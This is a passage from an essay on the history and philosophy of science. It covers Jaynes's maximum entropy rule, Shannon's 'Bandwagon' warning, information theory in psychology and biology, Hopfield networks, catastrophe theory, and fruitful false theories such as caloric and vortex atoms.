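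Jaynes later illustrated the rule with a die whose average roll is 4.5, rather than the 3.5 of a fair die. The rule makes each number about 1.45 times as likely as the number below it, so the probabilities rise from about 0.054 for a one to 0.35 for a six.

Shannon had used almost the same rule in 1948, for a different purpose. He considered an engineer who builds a code for English using only the frequencies of the letters. The engineer should design for the source with the greatest entropy among those with the right frequencies, and that entropy is the channel capacity needed. The length of the code for each letter depends only on that letter's frequency, so the average length will be the same whatever other patterns English contains. Similarly, a code designed for Jaynes's probabilities uses an average of about 2.33 bits per roll on any die that averages 4.5, even one that only ever shows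 fours and fives. But the die's real probabilities may be nothing like the ones Jaynes's rule assigns.

Critics find it odd to derive a gas's pressure from a description of somebody's ignorance, since the gas has that pressure whether or not anybody knows its energy. Jaynes replied that the rule predicts only what the known constraints imply, and that a wrong prediction is a sign of a further constraint, which is how physicists make discoveries. That is a fair account of good practice, but it also means that no failed prediction counts against the rule itself.

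In 1971 Kenneth Friedman and Abner Shimony found a conflict between Jaynes's rule and ordinary probability theory. Someone who learns that a die's average is 4.5 could treat this as evidence and update on it in the usual way. Friedman and Shimony showed that the result can agree with Jaynes's rule in general only if the person had been certain beforehand that the average would be 3.5. Defenders answer that a constraint on the probabilities is not an event that one can assign a probability to in advance, so the usual way of updating does not apply. That may well be right, but then they need another argument that the rule is the proper response to such a constraint.

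The last objection is that, for a quantity that varies continuously, the distribution with the greatest entropy depends on the scale used. Given only that a square's side is between 1 and 2 metres, the rule makes all lengths in that range equally likely. Given the same limits expressed as areas, it makes all areas between 1 and 4 square metres equally likely, which gives different probabilities for the same square. In statistical mechanics the laws of motion suggest a natural scale, because they preserve volume in the space of positions and momenta. People have since used the rule to sharpen astronomical images and to map the habitats of species, where no law of motion provides a scale and the analyst has to choose one.

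## Shannon's warning about the information theory bandwagon

The gamblers and mathematicians who found new uses for Shannon's entropy all relied on exact properties of the formula, but many others who took up information theory in its first decade relied mainly on the theory's name. John Pierce, an engineer who worked with Shannon at Bell Labs, thought the theory was so new that many of the first people to write about it did not really understand it. In *The Early Days of Information Theory* (Pierce, 1973), he judged most of the papers published on it up to 1950 irrelevant to Shannon's work.

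*TMI*, a chapter in a biography of Shannon, describes what followed. In December 1953 the magazine *Fortune* introduced the theory to a mass readership and suggested that it might one day rank with relativity and quantum theory. Shannon had seen a draft and asked for a "much more modest and realistic view", but the writer, Francis Bello, did not tone down his claims. One scientist proposed studying birdsong with information theory, reasoning that birds have to communicate in the presence of noise. Mentioning the theory also helped people get research money.

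The theory's terms caused problems in the Soviet Union. According to Monoskop's *Information theory*, an annotated bibliography, the editor of the 1953 Russian translation of Shannon's paper removed the words "information", "communication" and "mathematical" throughout. The editor also assured readers that this entropy had nothing to do with the entropy of physics. By contrast, two years later three Soviet specialists in military computing counted any influence of the environment on a living thing as information.

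### The editorials

In December 1955, Louis de Rosa, chairman of the Institute of Radio Engineers' professional group on information theory, asked its members how far their interests should extend. De Rosa (1955) reported in *In which fields do we graze?* that some feared the group would become purely academic if it left applications to the specialists in each field. Others wanted to include psychology and biology, and so study communication from one brain to another. At least one other faction wanted to limit the group to radio, electronics and wires, excluding even computers and television.

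Shannon replied in March 1956 with a short editorial called "The Bandwagon". He wrote that information theory had "perhaps been ballooned to an importance beyond its actual accomplishments". Its core, he said, was a branch of mathematics, and its main results were "aimed in a very specific direction" that might be irrelevant to psychology or economics. Applying it elsewhere required "the slow tedious process of hypothesis and experimental verification", not just translating words to a new field.

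Shannon gave the example of a person who behaves in some situations like an ideal decoder. That would be a fact about people, and only experiments in many different situations could establish it. If a person meets the conditions of one of Shannon's theorems, its conclusion must hold, but no theorem can show that the person meets them.

Shannon wrote in the editorial that he expected many concepts from information theory to prove useful in other fields, and that some results were already promising. People sometimes cite it as if he had told those fields to leave his theory alone. Much of the editorial was about his own field, where he wanted fewer and better papers. He may have become more pessimistic later. The engineer Myron Tribus recalled a private conversation in 1961 in which Shannon called applications outside communication suspect.

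The mathematician Norbert Wiener, who founded cybernetics (the study of control and communication in animals and machines), disagreed with Shannon about the remedy. In *What is information theory?* (Wiener, 1956), he urged a return to a general statistical theory of communication that would belong to all the sciences. He complained that people had instead raised one concept, the measure of information, above all the others.

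Elias (1958), in *Two Famous Papers*, made fun of two articles that kept arriving under different titles. In the first, "Information Theory, Photosynthesis and Religion", an engineer or physicist notices that psychology also has something like codes, noise and entropy, announces that psychology now has a scientific basis, and leaves the details to the psychologists. Elias advised such authors to "give up larceny for a life of honest toil" by finding a competent psychologist, so that the two could spend several years learning from each other.

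Unlike the first article, which relies on borrowed words, the second proves real theorems, but it fails too. Its author starts with a hard radar problem, quietly replaces it with an easier, irrelevant one, and solves that in great generality. In every case of interest, the answer agrees with a result already in the literature.

### Reaction times

Pierce read a great deal of the psychology for a 1961 book. Mind Hacks' *Information theory and psychology* (2016) quotes him as saying that much of it merely attached new terms to "old and vague ideas". His judgment was unfair to the best work, which did what Shannon had asked.

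In 1952 William Hick, a psychologist at Cambridge, had people watch a set of lamps and press the key matching the one that lit up. Their reaction time grew with the logarithm of the number of lamps, so going from two lamps to four added about as much time as going from four to eight. Hick proposed that people gain information at a constant rate, like a channel working at its capacity. The next year Ray Hyman made some signals more frequent than others, which lowers the entropy without changing the number of signals. Average reaction times fell, as Hick's hypothesis implied.

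The pattern is real, and psychologists still call it Hick's law or the Hick–Hyman law, but the rate is not constant and depends heavily on the task. In a small pilot experiment in *Age-related dedifferentiation of cognitive and motor slowing*, young adults took about 300 milliseconds, plus 31 for each bit, to press the button that a light had marked. With eight equally likely buttons, or 3 bits, they therefore took about 393 milliseconds. When people had to press the button opposite the marked one, each bit took 68 milliseconds instead of 31. These times correspond to 15 and 32 bits per second, respectively.

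In some tasks the effect almost vanishes. J. A. Leonard reported in 1959 that the number of keys made hardly any difference when people rested their fingers on keys that vibrated as the signal to press. The evidence on practice is mixed. *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes* cites studies in which well-trained people responded equally fast however many choices they had. *The contribution of stimulus frequency and recency to set-size effects* cites others in which a sizeable effect remained after 5,000 or 15,000 trials.

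Donald Laming published a book in 1968 that used information theory to explain reaction times, but he later decided that the idea did not work. His main objection, which *Information-Theoretic Neural Decoding Reproduces Several Laws of Human Behavior* quotes, is that people in these experiments respond to one signal at a time, whereas Shannon's theorems are about long messages. For example, a choice among three equally likely options carries 1.585 bits of information. Encoding such choices one at a time takes at least 1.667 binary digits per choice on average. Five choices encoded together have 243 possible outcomes, which fit into 8 binary digits, or 1.6 per choice.

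The objection has less force against compression than against capacity. Identifying one of eight equally likely lamps takes exactly three binary digits, even if each signal is encoded separately. But sending information over a noisy channel at close to its capacity with few errors requires spreading each message over a long block, and somebody who must press a key at once cannot do that. Laming (2010), in *Statistical Information and Uncertainty*, concludes that deriving Hick's law from channel capacity requires assumptions that do not match the experiment.

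### The magical number seven

George Miller (1956) looked for channel capacity in simpler judgments. *The Magical Number Seven, Plus or Minus Two* describes experiments in which people heard one of several tones and took as long as they liked to say which it was. They never confused two or three tones and rarely confused four, but often made mistakes with five or more. With fourteen tones, each tone carried 3.8 bits, but the answers conveyed only about 2.5, as much as a perfect listener would convey with six tones. Adding more tones did not raise the figure, so Miller called it the listener's channel capacity.

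| What people judged | Capacity in bits | Categories they could tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Saltiness of water | 1.9 | About 4 |
| Loudness of a tone | 2.3 | About 5 |
| Pitch of a tone | 2.5 | About 6 |
| Position of a pointer on a line | 3.25 | About 10 |
| Position of a dot in a square | 4.6 | About 24 |
| Six features of a sound at once | 7.2 | About 150 |

Across all the one-dimensional judgments he could find, the average limit was 2.6 bits, with a standard deviation of 0.6. Changing the range of pitches by a factor of about 20 barely affected the limit, so it did not come from the ear's inability to hear small differences. People who could tell five high tones apart, and also five low ones, could not tell all ten apart when the experimenters combined them.

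This was a discovery, and Miller said that nobody would have done the experiments without information theory. Bits gave psychologists a common unit for comparing judgments of saltiness and pitch. But the work used neither of Shannon's coding theorems, and Miller advised his readers to think "variance" whenever he wrote "amount of information".

The same article also showed where the measure failed. People can repeat back about nine binary digits and about five short words, although a binary digit carries 1 bit and a word chosen from a list of 1,000 carries about 10. If memory held a fixed number of bits, people would remember only about a tenth as many words as digits. Miller concluded that immediate memory is limited by the number of familiar units, which he called *chunks*, rather than by the amount of information. Psychologists still use the concept of a chunk, which did not come from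 information theory.

### Why psychologists lost interest

In 2003 Duncan Luce, a mathematical psychologist who had attended a weekly seminar on information theory at MIT in the early 1950s, offered an explanation for why the theory had lost influence in psychology. Entropy depends only on a list of probabilities, not on which probability belongs to which signal. This suits telephone engineering, but tones have an order and some are closer together than others, and both facts affect how people respond.

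Laming prints the results of an experiment with ten loudness levels, from 68 to 86 decibels in steps of 2. Listeners heard the 76-decibel tone 215 times and identified it correctly 108 times. They were one step out 88 times, two steps out 18 times and three steps out once. Transmitted information doesn't take the size of these errors into account, so it would be the same if listeners had swapped the names of the quietest and loudest tones throughout. Luce and his colleagues had also found that each judgment depends on the one before, strongly when the two tones are close and hardly at all when they are far apart.

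*From Efficient Coding to Information Gain* is more favorable to the early work and counts Hick's reaction-time research and studies of pattern perception among its successes. It attributes the decline partly to the difficulty of measuring how uncertain people feel and of relating uncertainty to how good or bad the outcomes are for them.

Luce's explanation is convincing about entropy but less so about Shannon's theory as a whole. In the last part of the 1948 paper, the engineer specifies how bad each kind of error is, and the theory gives the number of bits needed to keep errors tolerable. The early psychologists mostly ignored this part, which supports Wiener's complaint that people had fixed on a single measure. In 2018 Noga Zaslavsky and colleagues used a related method to study colour words in more than 100 languages. They represented a word's meaning as a probability distribution over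 colours, so that similar colours overlap. The vocabularies came close to the best possible trade-off between using few bits and letting a listener work out which colour the speaker meant. *Whatever Happened to Information Theory in Psychology?* (UC Irvine School of Social Sciences, 2024) advertised a talk that revisited Luce's argument using such representations of meaning.

### Counting the bits in a human being

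Henry Quastler, a radiologist at the University of Illinois, led the attempt to bring information theory into biology, and edited a book of essays on it in 1953. In one essay he and the physicist Sidney Dancoff estimated how much information it takes to specify a human being. They got on the order of 10²⁸ bits by specifying every atom, and hundreds of times fewer by specifying every molecule. There was no biological reason to prefer either estimate. Calculating an entropy requires a set of alternatives with known probabilities, and nobody had such a set for people.

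Measuring DNA in bits also created a puzzle. Human DNA has about 3 billion pairs of letters, which can carry at most 2 bits each, so a fertilised egg seems to contain vastly less information than the adult it grows into. Michael Apter and Lewis Wolpert pointed out in 1965 that DNA works more like a set of instructions than a description, and brief instructions can produce an elaborate result. Kolmogorov complexity, then new, would have been a better fit than Shannon's measure.

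Herman Branson made a more modest attempt in the same book, calculating the information in proteins from how often each of the twenty kinds of amino acid occurs in them. The maximum is log₂ 20, or about 4.32 bits per amino acid. Chemists knew the composition of many proteins by then but the order of the amino acids in almost none, so Branson had to ignore order. His measure therefore gives a working protein the same score as a useless one with the same amino acids in a random order.

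At a 1956 symposium, Quastler conceded that information theory had not led to the discovery of new facts in biology, and that nobody had tested its account of known facts in a critical experiment. Few of the group's calculations could have been proved wrong, because there were no independent measurements to compare them with.

### The later successes

Thomas Schneider, Gary Stormo, Larry Gold and Andrzej Ehrenfeucht made such a comparison in 1986. Many proteins work by attaching to particular sites on DNA. To measure how much information marks these sites, one lines up all the known sites for a protein and looks at each position. A position scores 2 bits if the same one of the four DNA letters always appears there, 1 bit if only two letters appear and are equally common, and 0 bits if all four are equally common.

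One can also work out how many bits the protein needs. A pattern worth 12 bits turns up about once in every 4,096 (2¹²) positions of random DNA, so if a protein has to find one site in every 4,096 positions, its sites should score about 12 bits. For most of the proteins Schneider and his colleagues studied, the two numbers were close, even though they come from different data and could easily have disagreed.

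The sites where the virus T7 starts copying its genes were an exception, scoring 35 bits when 17 would have been enough. Schneider and Stormo made many altered versions of the site, kept those that still worked in living bacteria, and found that the copying enzyme uses only about 18 bits. They suggested that a second protein might attach to the same place. In 1990 Schneider and Michael Stephens turned the scores into *sequence logos*, diagrams in which taller letters mark the positions with more information, and biologists now use them routinely.

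Quastler's group could not have done this in the 1950s, because biologists had no collections of DNA sequences then. The work also took the kind of team Elias had recommended, with Gold, a molecular biologist, and Ehrenfeucht, a mathematician.

The idea that the nervous system encodes the world efficiently also dates from the bandwagon years, and it lasted too. Fred Attneave proposed in 1954 that perception removes redundancy, and Horace Barlow soon developed a similar idea about nerve cells. In 1981 Simon Laughlin tested a version of it on flies. A cell in the fly's eye can produce only a limited range of responses. If it has four distinguishable levels and uses them equally often, each response carries 2 bits. If it uses one level 70% of the time and the others 10% each, a response carries only 1.36 bits on average. An efficient cell should therefore be most sensitive to the contrasts that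 flies meet most often.

Laughlin measured how often different contrasts occur in natural scenes and calculated the best response curve from them, without adjusting anything to fit the cells. The curve he recorded from the cells closely matched it. But he still needed the structure that Luce said was missing, because entropy would be just as high if the four levels were assigned to contrasts in a scrambled order. Laughlin had to add a fact about the cells, that their response rises steadily with contrast.

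In 2001 Barlow revised part of the theory, writing that he had overemphasised compression and that the brain benefits from recognising redundancy because redundancy reveals regularities in the world. The visual cortex has far more nerve cells than the optic nerve has fibres, which is hard to explain if the brain mainly works to compress its messages.

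## Structural transfer and borrowed vocabulary

Biologists in the 1950s took little more from information theory than its terms, whereas later work on DNA binding sites used the theory for a calculation that the data could have contradicted. The same distinction applies whenever a formalism moves to a new field. In *structural transfer*, theorems or derivations carry over because their assumptions hold in the new field. In *vocabulary borrowing*, only the words or the picture carry over. A transfer can still be structural if a theorem's terms change meaning, as when payoffs became fitness in biology, provided the assumptions hold under the new meaning.

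### Analogies and templates

Most transfers start as analogies. The philosopher Mary Hesse divided a partial match between two things into the *positive analogy*, the features they are known to share; the *negative analogy*, their known differences; and the *neutral analogy*, the features nobody has checked yet. Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which electrons circle the nucleus in fixed orbits, worked for hydrogen. But according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, its neutral analogies proved negative for atoms with more than one electron. Discoveries come from neutral analogies, but people who borrow vocabulary tend to count them as positive without checking.

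In *Structure-Mapping*, the psychologist Dedre Gentner (1983) separates attributes of one thing, such as the sun's being yellow, from relations between things, such as the sun's attracting a planet. People who hear that an atom is like the solar system keep the relations and drop the attributes. They also prefer relations that belong to a connected system. "More massive than" carries over to the nucleus and the electron, but "hotter than" does not, because only mass is tied to the forces and the motion. If the planet were heavier than the sun, the sun would revolve around it. Gentner calls a match in attributes alone a "mere appearance" match, as when someone says a sunflower looks like the sun.

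This is a theory of how people interpret analogies, not of when the analogies are correct. Gentner and Jeziorski (1993) report that adults judge an analogy sounder when the two fields share a system of relations. But a system can be coherent and still be false of the new field, so judging an analogy sound does little to show that it is correct.

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys calls equations and methods that scientists reuse in many subjects *computational templates*, and thinks scientists choose them largely because they can solve them. This suggests that the same few equations may turn up everywhere simply because scientists can solve only a few. Knuuttila and Loettgers (2014), in *Magnets, spins, and neurons*, reply that solvability is only part of the explanation. They propose the *model template*, a mathematical form combined with a general idea of the kind of process it describes.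 Their main example is a model of magnets that scientists adapted to describe memory.

### A test

Four steps help to distinguish structural transfer from vocabulary borrowing:

1. Name the theorem or derivation that is supposed to carry over.
2. Check its assumptions in the new field.
3. Find a result there that could have come out otherwise.
4. Delete the borrowed words and see whether anything is lost.

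Losada's use of Lorenz's equations failed at the second step. The last step needs some care, because the borrowed words can be deleted even from a good transfer. After a structural transfer, one can restate the result in the new field's own terms, but its proof still depends on the imported mathematics. After vocabulary borrowing, the restatement contains only what people in the field already knew.

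### Magnets and memory

The Ising model represents a magnet as a grid of tiny magnets called spins, each pointing up or down. Neighbouring spins tend to line up, but heat disturbs them. In the 1920s Ernst Ising found that a single row of spins never becomes magnetic as it cools, and wrongly concluded that the same was true in higher dimensions. In the 1940s Lars Onsager showed that a two-dimensional grid does change abruptly at a critical temperature, as iron does at about 770 °C. Quanta Magazine's *The Strange Physics That Gave Birth to AI* (2025) compares using this model to predict the behaviour of real materials to planning surgery with a stick figure, but adds that the approach often works.

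In the 1970s physicists adapted the model to *spin glasses*, in which some pairs of spins tend to line up and others to point in opposite directions. No arrangement can satisfy every pair, so a spin glass has many stable arrangements instead of two.

Hopfield (1982), in *Neural networks and physical systems with emergent collective computational abilities*, used this to model a memory that recovers a whole item from a part of it. Given "& Wannier, (1941)", it should produce the full reference (which happens to be to a paper on the Ising model). In the network, V_i is 1 if neuron i is firing and 0 if it isn't, and T_ij is the strength of the connection from neuron j to neuron i. From time to time each neuron adds up its input,

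h_i = Σ_j T_ij V_j,

and switches on if h_i is positive, switches off if it is negative, and otherwise stays as it is. Hopfield defined the energy of the network as

E = −½ Σ_{i≠j} T_ij V_i V_j,

which has the same form as the energy of a spin glass.

Suppose that neuron i updates and its value changes by ΔV_i. Only the terms containing V_i change, so

ΔE = −½ ΔV_i Σ_j (T_ij + T_ji) V_j.

If the connections are symmetric (T_ij = T_ji), this simplifies to ΔE = −ΔV_i h_i. A neuron switches on only when h_i is positive and off only when h_i is negative, so ΔV_i and h_i have the same sign and the energy falls. If the neuron doesn't change, neither does the energy. There are finitely many states and the network can never return to one it has left, so it must eventually stop changing.

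The stopping points serve as memories. To store the pattern 110 in three neurons, Hopfield's rule gives the first two a mutual connection of +1 and connects each of them to the third with −1. If the network starts at 100, the second neuron receives an input of +1 and switches on, which completes the pattern.

The proof fails without symmetry, because the sum in ΔE then includes the neuron's outgoing connections, which don't affect whether it switches. For example, two neurons, A and B, can have thresholds set so that A fires exactly when B does and B fires exactly when A does not. Starting from 00, they go to 01, 11, 10 and back to 00, and never settle.

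Real neurons are not generally connected symmetrically. As Hopfield acknowledged, one may connect to another that has no connection back. He therefore simulated networks without this symmetry. Thirty neurons with random asymmetric connections usually settled into one of a few states, though they sometimes cycled or wandered chaotically near one state. When he stored memories using only one-way connections, the network made more errors but still had stable states.

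The transfer to artificial networks passes the test. The derivation is the energy argument, which requires symmetric connections, and a chip's builder can make them symmetric. In Hopfield's simulations, recall broke down above about 0.15 memories per neuron. In the mid-1980s Daniel Amit, Hanoch Gutfreund and Haim Sompolinsky calculated this limit with mathematics that physicists had developed for spin glasses, and got about 0.14. The two figures could easily have disagreed. The proof is about a number that can only go down, and it would hold even if that number were not called "energy".

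As a theory of brains, the model shows only that many simple units can store and complete memories without a central plan. This was worth knowing, since evolution doesn't plan circuits as engineers do, but it doesn't show that brains remember in this way. The theorem does not cover brains, and the simulations suggest only that the behaviour can survive some asymmetry in the connections. According to Physics Today, Hopfield wrote down the model with simplicity in mind more than neurobiological realism. He later relaxed another simplification, the all-or-nothing neuron, in *Neurons with graded response have collective computational properties* (1984).

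Humphreys's point about solvability also partly applies here. Knuuttila and Loettgers note that Hopfield chose symmetric connections because they made the model tractable. But when he borrowed from spin glasses, physicists were still arguing about whether their method for solving spin glasses was sound, so he can't have chosen them simply because they were easy to solve. He took the idea that the collective behaviour of many interacting units does not depend much on the details.

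### Catastrophe theory

The French mathematician René Thom developed catastrophe theory to describe how gradual causes produce sudden changes. The theory applies to systems that settle at the minimum of some quantity, called a *potential*, as a ball settles at the bottom of a bowl. *Control factors* slowly change the bowl's shape. Thom's theorem, which Bernard Malgrange and John Mather helped to prove, is roughly that with at most four control factors, the equilibria of a typical system can appear and disappear in only seven ways.

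The most popular of the seven is the *cusp*. Its potential is x⁴/4 − ax²/2 − bx, where x is the state of the system and a and b are the control factors, so its equilibria are the solutions of x³ − ax − b = 0. If a is 3 and b rises slowly from −3, x rises smoothly until b reaches 2, when the minimum it occupies vanishes and x jumps from −1 to 2. If b then falls, x doesn't jump back until b reaches −2. This dependence on history is called *hysteresis*. When a is negative, there are no jumps.

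The British mathematician E. C. Zeeman applied the theory to behaviour. *Catastrophe Theory*, his 1976 article for *Scientific American*, describes a dog that is both angry and afraid. The ethologist Konrad Lorenz had suggested judging a dog's rage by how far it opens its mouth and fear by how flat its ears are. In Zeeman's model, b is roughly rage minus fear, while a increases with both. An angry dog that becomes steadily more frightened keeps attacking until it suddenly flees. Zeeman offered similar models of stock-market crashes, self-pity, and nations that go to war under pressure from threat and cost.

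The theorem requires a potential, and nobody had found one for the behaviour of dogs. Zeeman suggested that stable states of the brain might fill that role. But he also noted that the brain has stable cycles, such as the alpha rhythm, and that nobody yet knew the rules for jumps between cycles. He called the account of the dog "a phenomenological model only" and said that it could not yet explain the behaviour. Thom's method was similar. In *Continuous models*, the method is to assume that a differential model underlies a process and draw conclusions from that assumption alone, without knowing the model.

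Some of Zeeman's predictions were testable. One was that a fish fleeing a larger one should turn to defend its nest at a certain distance from the nest, and that a fish chasing an intruder away should give up at a greater distance. But this follows from the assumption that a fish tends to keep doing what it is already doing, and doesn't depend on the cusp or any theorem.

*A critique of applied catastrophe theory in the behavioral sciences* (Hector Sussmann and Raphael Zahler, 1978) uses a model of war by Zeeman and Carlos Isnard as its example. Sussmann and Zahler argued that the catastrophes were "only a restatement of the fact that discontinuities exist", that the models used no deep mathematics, and that better and simpler tools were available. Critics also objected that many applications used time as a control factor, which the theory doesn't allow. They were especially scornful of a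 model of the 1972 disturbances at Gartree Prison, because Zeeman measured the prisoners' tension by adding up sickness, applications to the governor and welfare visits.

The defenders had some good replies. Poston (1978), in *On deducing the presence of catastrophes*, cites letters to *Nature* pointing out errors and misquotations in an earlier attack by the same critics. The physicist Michael Berry wrote one of the replies in *Nature*, *In support of catastrophe theory* (1977). The economist Barkley Rosser, who later reviewed the dispute in *The Rise and Fall of Catastrophe Theory Applications in Economics* (2003), agrees with the critics about the prison example but thinks other criticisms went too far. Sussmann and Zahler had argued that one can fit some surface to any set of points, so local data can never confirm the shape of the whole. Rosser answers that this would rule out testing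 any nonlinear statistical model. He also lists economic models that meet the mathematical conditions, including Tönu Puu's work on regional trade.

But meeting the conditions isn't enough to make the theorem useful. In what Rosser considers perhaps the most influential application in economics, Hal Varian started from explicit equations for national income and capital. Anyone with such equations can find the jumps by studying them directly, so they have less need of Thom's classification. The theorem is most useful to people who have good reason to believe that a potential exists but don't know its exact form.

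Optics meets this description. Light follows paths along which small deviations don't change the travel time to first order, so travel time plays the role of the potential, whatever the lens. Sunlight passing through the rippled surface of a swimming pool makes a net of bright lines on the floor. Each point of the surface sends light to a point on the floor, and the bright lines mark where this mapping folds over on itself. Hassler Whitney proved in 1955 that only two kinds of fold in such a mapping between surfaces survive small disturbances, the smooth fold line and the cusp. As this result predicts, the bright lines are smooth at almost any moment except at sharp points of one particular shape, however the water moves. Thom's list adds the forms that appear briefly as the pattern changes.

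Rosser traces the first clear account of a stable cusp to Christiaan Huygens's work on light in 1654, so the use of this mathematics in optics was hardly unforeseen. Most economists dropped catastrophe theory, but mathematicians, who had never expected as much of it, still regard it as a sound part of the study of singularities, the points where smooth mappings fold or pinch.

### When the analogy comes first

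Some work fails the test when it appears but looks better decades later. In 1954 B. G. Cragg and H. N. V. Temperley suggested that neurons might be organised like the interacting atoms of a magnet. They described a resemblance but had no theorem about neurons, so under the test their paper would have counted as vocabulary borrowing. Hopfield's proof came 28 years later. That verdict would still have been right, because the test is about what a piece of work has established, and Cragg and Temperley claimed only to examine "a possible analogy".

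Knuuttila and Loettgers regard Cragg and Temperley's loose analogy as an early transfer of the idea that interaction produces the properties of neural networks. But Hopfield's article doesn't cite Cragg and Temperley, and it draws on a more specific analogy, with spin glasses, that nobody could have made in 1954. So their paper may have contributed very little to Hopfield's success.

A ban on loose analogy would still have been a mistake, since Hopfield's article begins with one. Its opening question is whether a system of simple neurons might have collective properties like the stable patterns of magnets and flowing fluids, and the article answers with a proof and simulations. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* describes analogies as widely recognised aids to discovery. Historians have found them throughout the work of Kepler and Maxwell, according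 to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science.

Everyday research seems to rely on closer comparisons. In the 1990s the psychologist Kevin Dunbar recorded meetings in molecular biology laboratories and found that the scientists often used analogies but nearly always drew them from biology. A ban on distant analogies would therefore have made little difference to most meetings, but it would have hindered rare cases like Hopfield's.

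A narrower rule would prevent most of the damage. People could publish an analogy as a question, but not as a result until they had direct evidence from the new field or a theorem whose assumptions they had checked. Zeeman came close to following this rule when he called the dog model only phenomenological, but he also wrote in his article that catastrophe theory could provide a mathematical language for the "inexact" sciences. Hopfield tried at least one other analogy before spin glasses, with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. He gave it up when he couldn't find rules that made the network settle into its memories.

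## Fruitful theories that turned out false

Hopfield's theorem about networks holds whether or not brains store memories as his network does. Similarly, reasoning that people developed for a theory can solve problems elsewhere even if the theory is wrong about its own subject.

### Laudan's list

Laudan (1981), in *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, listed twelve theories that had once been successful but whose central terms, as far as we can tell, refer to nothing. They include the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the four humours of medicine, phlogiston (a substance that burning things were thought to give off), caloric (a fluid of heat) and the ether that supposedly carried light. Laudan argued that such theories cannot be even approximately true, just as no theory of genes could be if there were no genes. He also said that many of them had been successful by every criterion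 he could think of, including fertility. This directly challenges McMullin's claim that fertile theories are probably close to the truth.

Laudan guessed that there were half a dozen fruitful theories that turned out false for every successful one that refers to real things. He chose his examples himself, so they don't show how common such theories are. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Realism and Theory Change in Science*, Mizrahi later took a random sample of 40 theories and found that scientists still accepted 72% of them. This doesn't settle much either, because the question is whether the theories scientists accept are true.

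In the 1990s Philip Kitcher and Stathis Psillos independently gave the reply that most realists now use. They argued that a successful prediction supports only the parts of a theory that helped to produce it, and that later theories have kept these parts. Kyle Stanford objected that this reply is too easy, because realists use today's theories to decide both which parts of an old theory were true and which parts made it successful. Psillos answered that one can tell what a derivation relied on without knowing which theory came next.

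### Carnot's engines

Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, wanted to know how much work a heat engine could produce and whether another substance would work better than steam. In an 1824 book, he compared the engine to a waterwheel. He thought caloric, the supposed fluid of heat, flowed from the hot boiler to the cold condenser just as water falls over a wheel, with none of it lost.

Carnot considered an ideal *reversible* engine, which can also run backwards, using work to carry heat from the condenser to the boiler. He argued that no engine working between the same temperatures could produce more work from the same heat. Suppose one did, producing 30 units of work from 100 units of heat where the reversible engine produces 20. The better engine could then drive the reversible one backwards.

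| Machine | Heat taken from boiler | Heat given to condenser, if caloric never disappears | Heat given to condenser, in fact | Work produced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better engine | 100 | 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Reversible engine, run backwards | −100 | −100 | −80 | −20 |
| Both together | 0 | 0 | −10 | 10 |

If caloric never disappears, the pair produces 10 units of work from nothing, which Carnot took to be impossible. But James Joule's experiments in the 1840s showed that heat and work can turn into each other, so an engine gives its condenser less heat than it took from the boiler. The pair then gets its 10 units of work by cooling the condenser, which doesn't create energy, so Carnot's contradiction disappears.

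In 1850 Rudolf Clausius repaired the proof by assuming that heat does not flow from a cold body to a hot one unless something else changes too. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, assumed instead that no machine working in a cycle can produce work by drawing heat from a single body. The rest of Carnot's argument needed no change, because it depends only on the heat and work that go into and out of the engines, and not on whether heat is a fluid or the motion of molecules.

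Psillos thought that the successes of the caloric theory did not depend on the assumption that heat is a substance. Chang, in *Preservative Realism and Its Discontents*, replies that beliefs about material caloric were central to those successes. Both are partly right about Carnot, who used the false assumption but could have used a weaker one.

The philosopher Peter Vickers has proposed that a false assumption deserves no credit for a result if it contributed only by implying a weaker claim that would have been enough. Carnot assumed that caloric never disappears and that work cannot come from nothing. Together, these assumptions imply Kelvin's principle, because a machine that exchanged caloric with only one body would have to give back all that it took, so any work it did would come from nothing. Kelvin's principle is enough to prove Carnot's result, and physicists still accept it.

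The reasoning was soon useful outside engineering. In 1849 Kelvin's brother James Thomson noticed that water expands when it freezes and so can lift a weight. If water froze at the same temperature under pressure, an engine could produce work without any fall in temperature, which is impossible in Carnot's theory. He concluded that pressure must lower the freezing point, and calculated a drop of about 0.0075 °C per atmosphere. Kelvin measured the effect the next year and found close agreement. Nobody had observed it before, and James Thomson had predicted it while still assuming that caloric never disappears.

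Carnot's comparison of a heat engine to a waterwheel was partly right. For every 423 joules of heat that a reversible engine takes from a boiler at 423 kelvins (150 °C), it does 110 joules of work and releases 313 joules of heat to a condenser at 313 kelvins (40 °C). Less heat leaves than enters, but heat divided by temperature equals 1 joule per kelvin at both ends. This ratio measures the flow of what Clausius later named entropy, and in 1911 Hugh Callendar pointed out that entropy behaves much as Carnot had said caloric does. The match fails for real engines, in which friction creates entropy.

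### Knotted atoms

In 1858 Hermann von Helmholtz proved that in a fluid without friction, a closed ring of whirling fluid can never break or come undone. The Scottish physicist Peter Guthrie Tait showed Kelvin similar behavior in smoke rings, and in 1867 Kelvin proposed that atoms are such vortices in the ether. This would explain why atoms last forever, and if the vortices could be knotted, different knots could be different elements. Kelvin suggested that a sodium atom might be two linked rings, since sodium gives off two yellow spectral lines very close together.

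The theory raised the question of how many simple knots there are. Tait began listing them in the 1870s, classifying each by the smallest number of crossings in any drawing of it. Not counting mirror images, there is one knot with three crossings, one with four, two with five, three with six and seven with seven. But he had no way to prove that two knots were different. In 1974 Kenneth Perko showed that two ten-crossing entries in a nineteenth-century table were the same knot.

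Kelvin could not prove that his vortices were stable, and he eventually gave up the theory. Physicists later abandoned the ether as well, but mathematicians went on studying knots. In 1984 Vaughan Jones, who was working on algebras that came out of quantum mechanics, found a formula that assigns a polynomial to each knot. Knots with different polynomials are different knots. Within a few years mathematicians had used the polynomial to prove one of Tait's conjectures, that a drawing of a knot has the fewest possible crossings if the string passes alternately over and under and no crossing can be removed by twisting part of the drawing. In 1989 Edward Witten derived Jones's polynomial from a quantum field theory.

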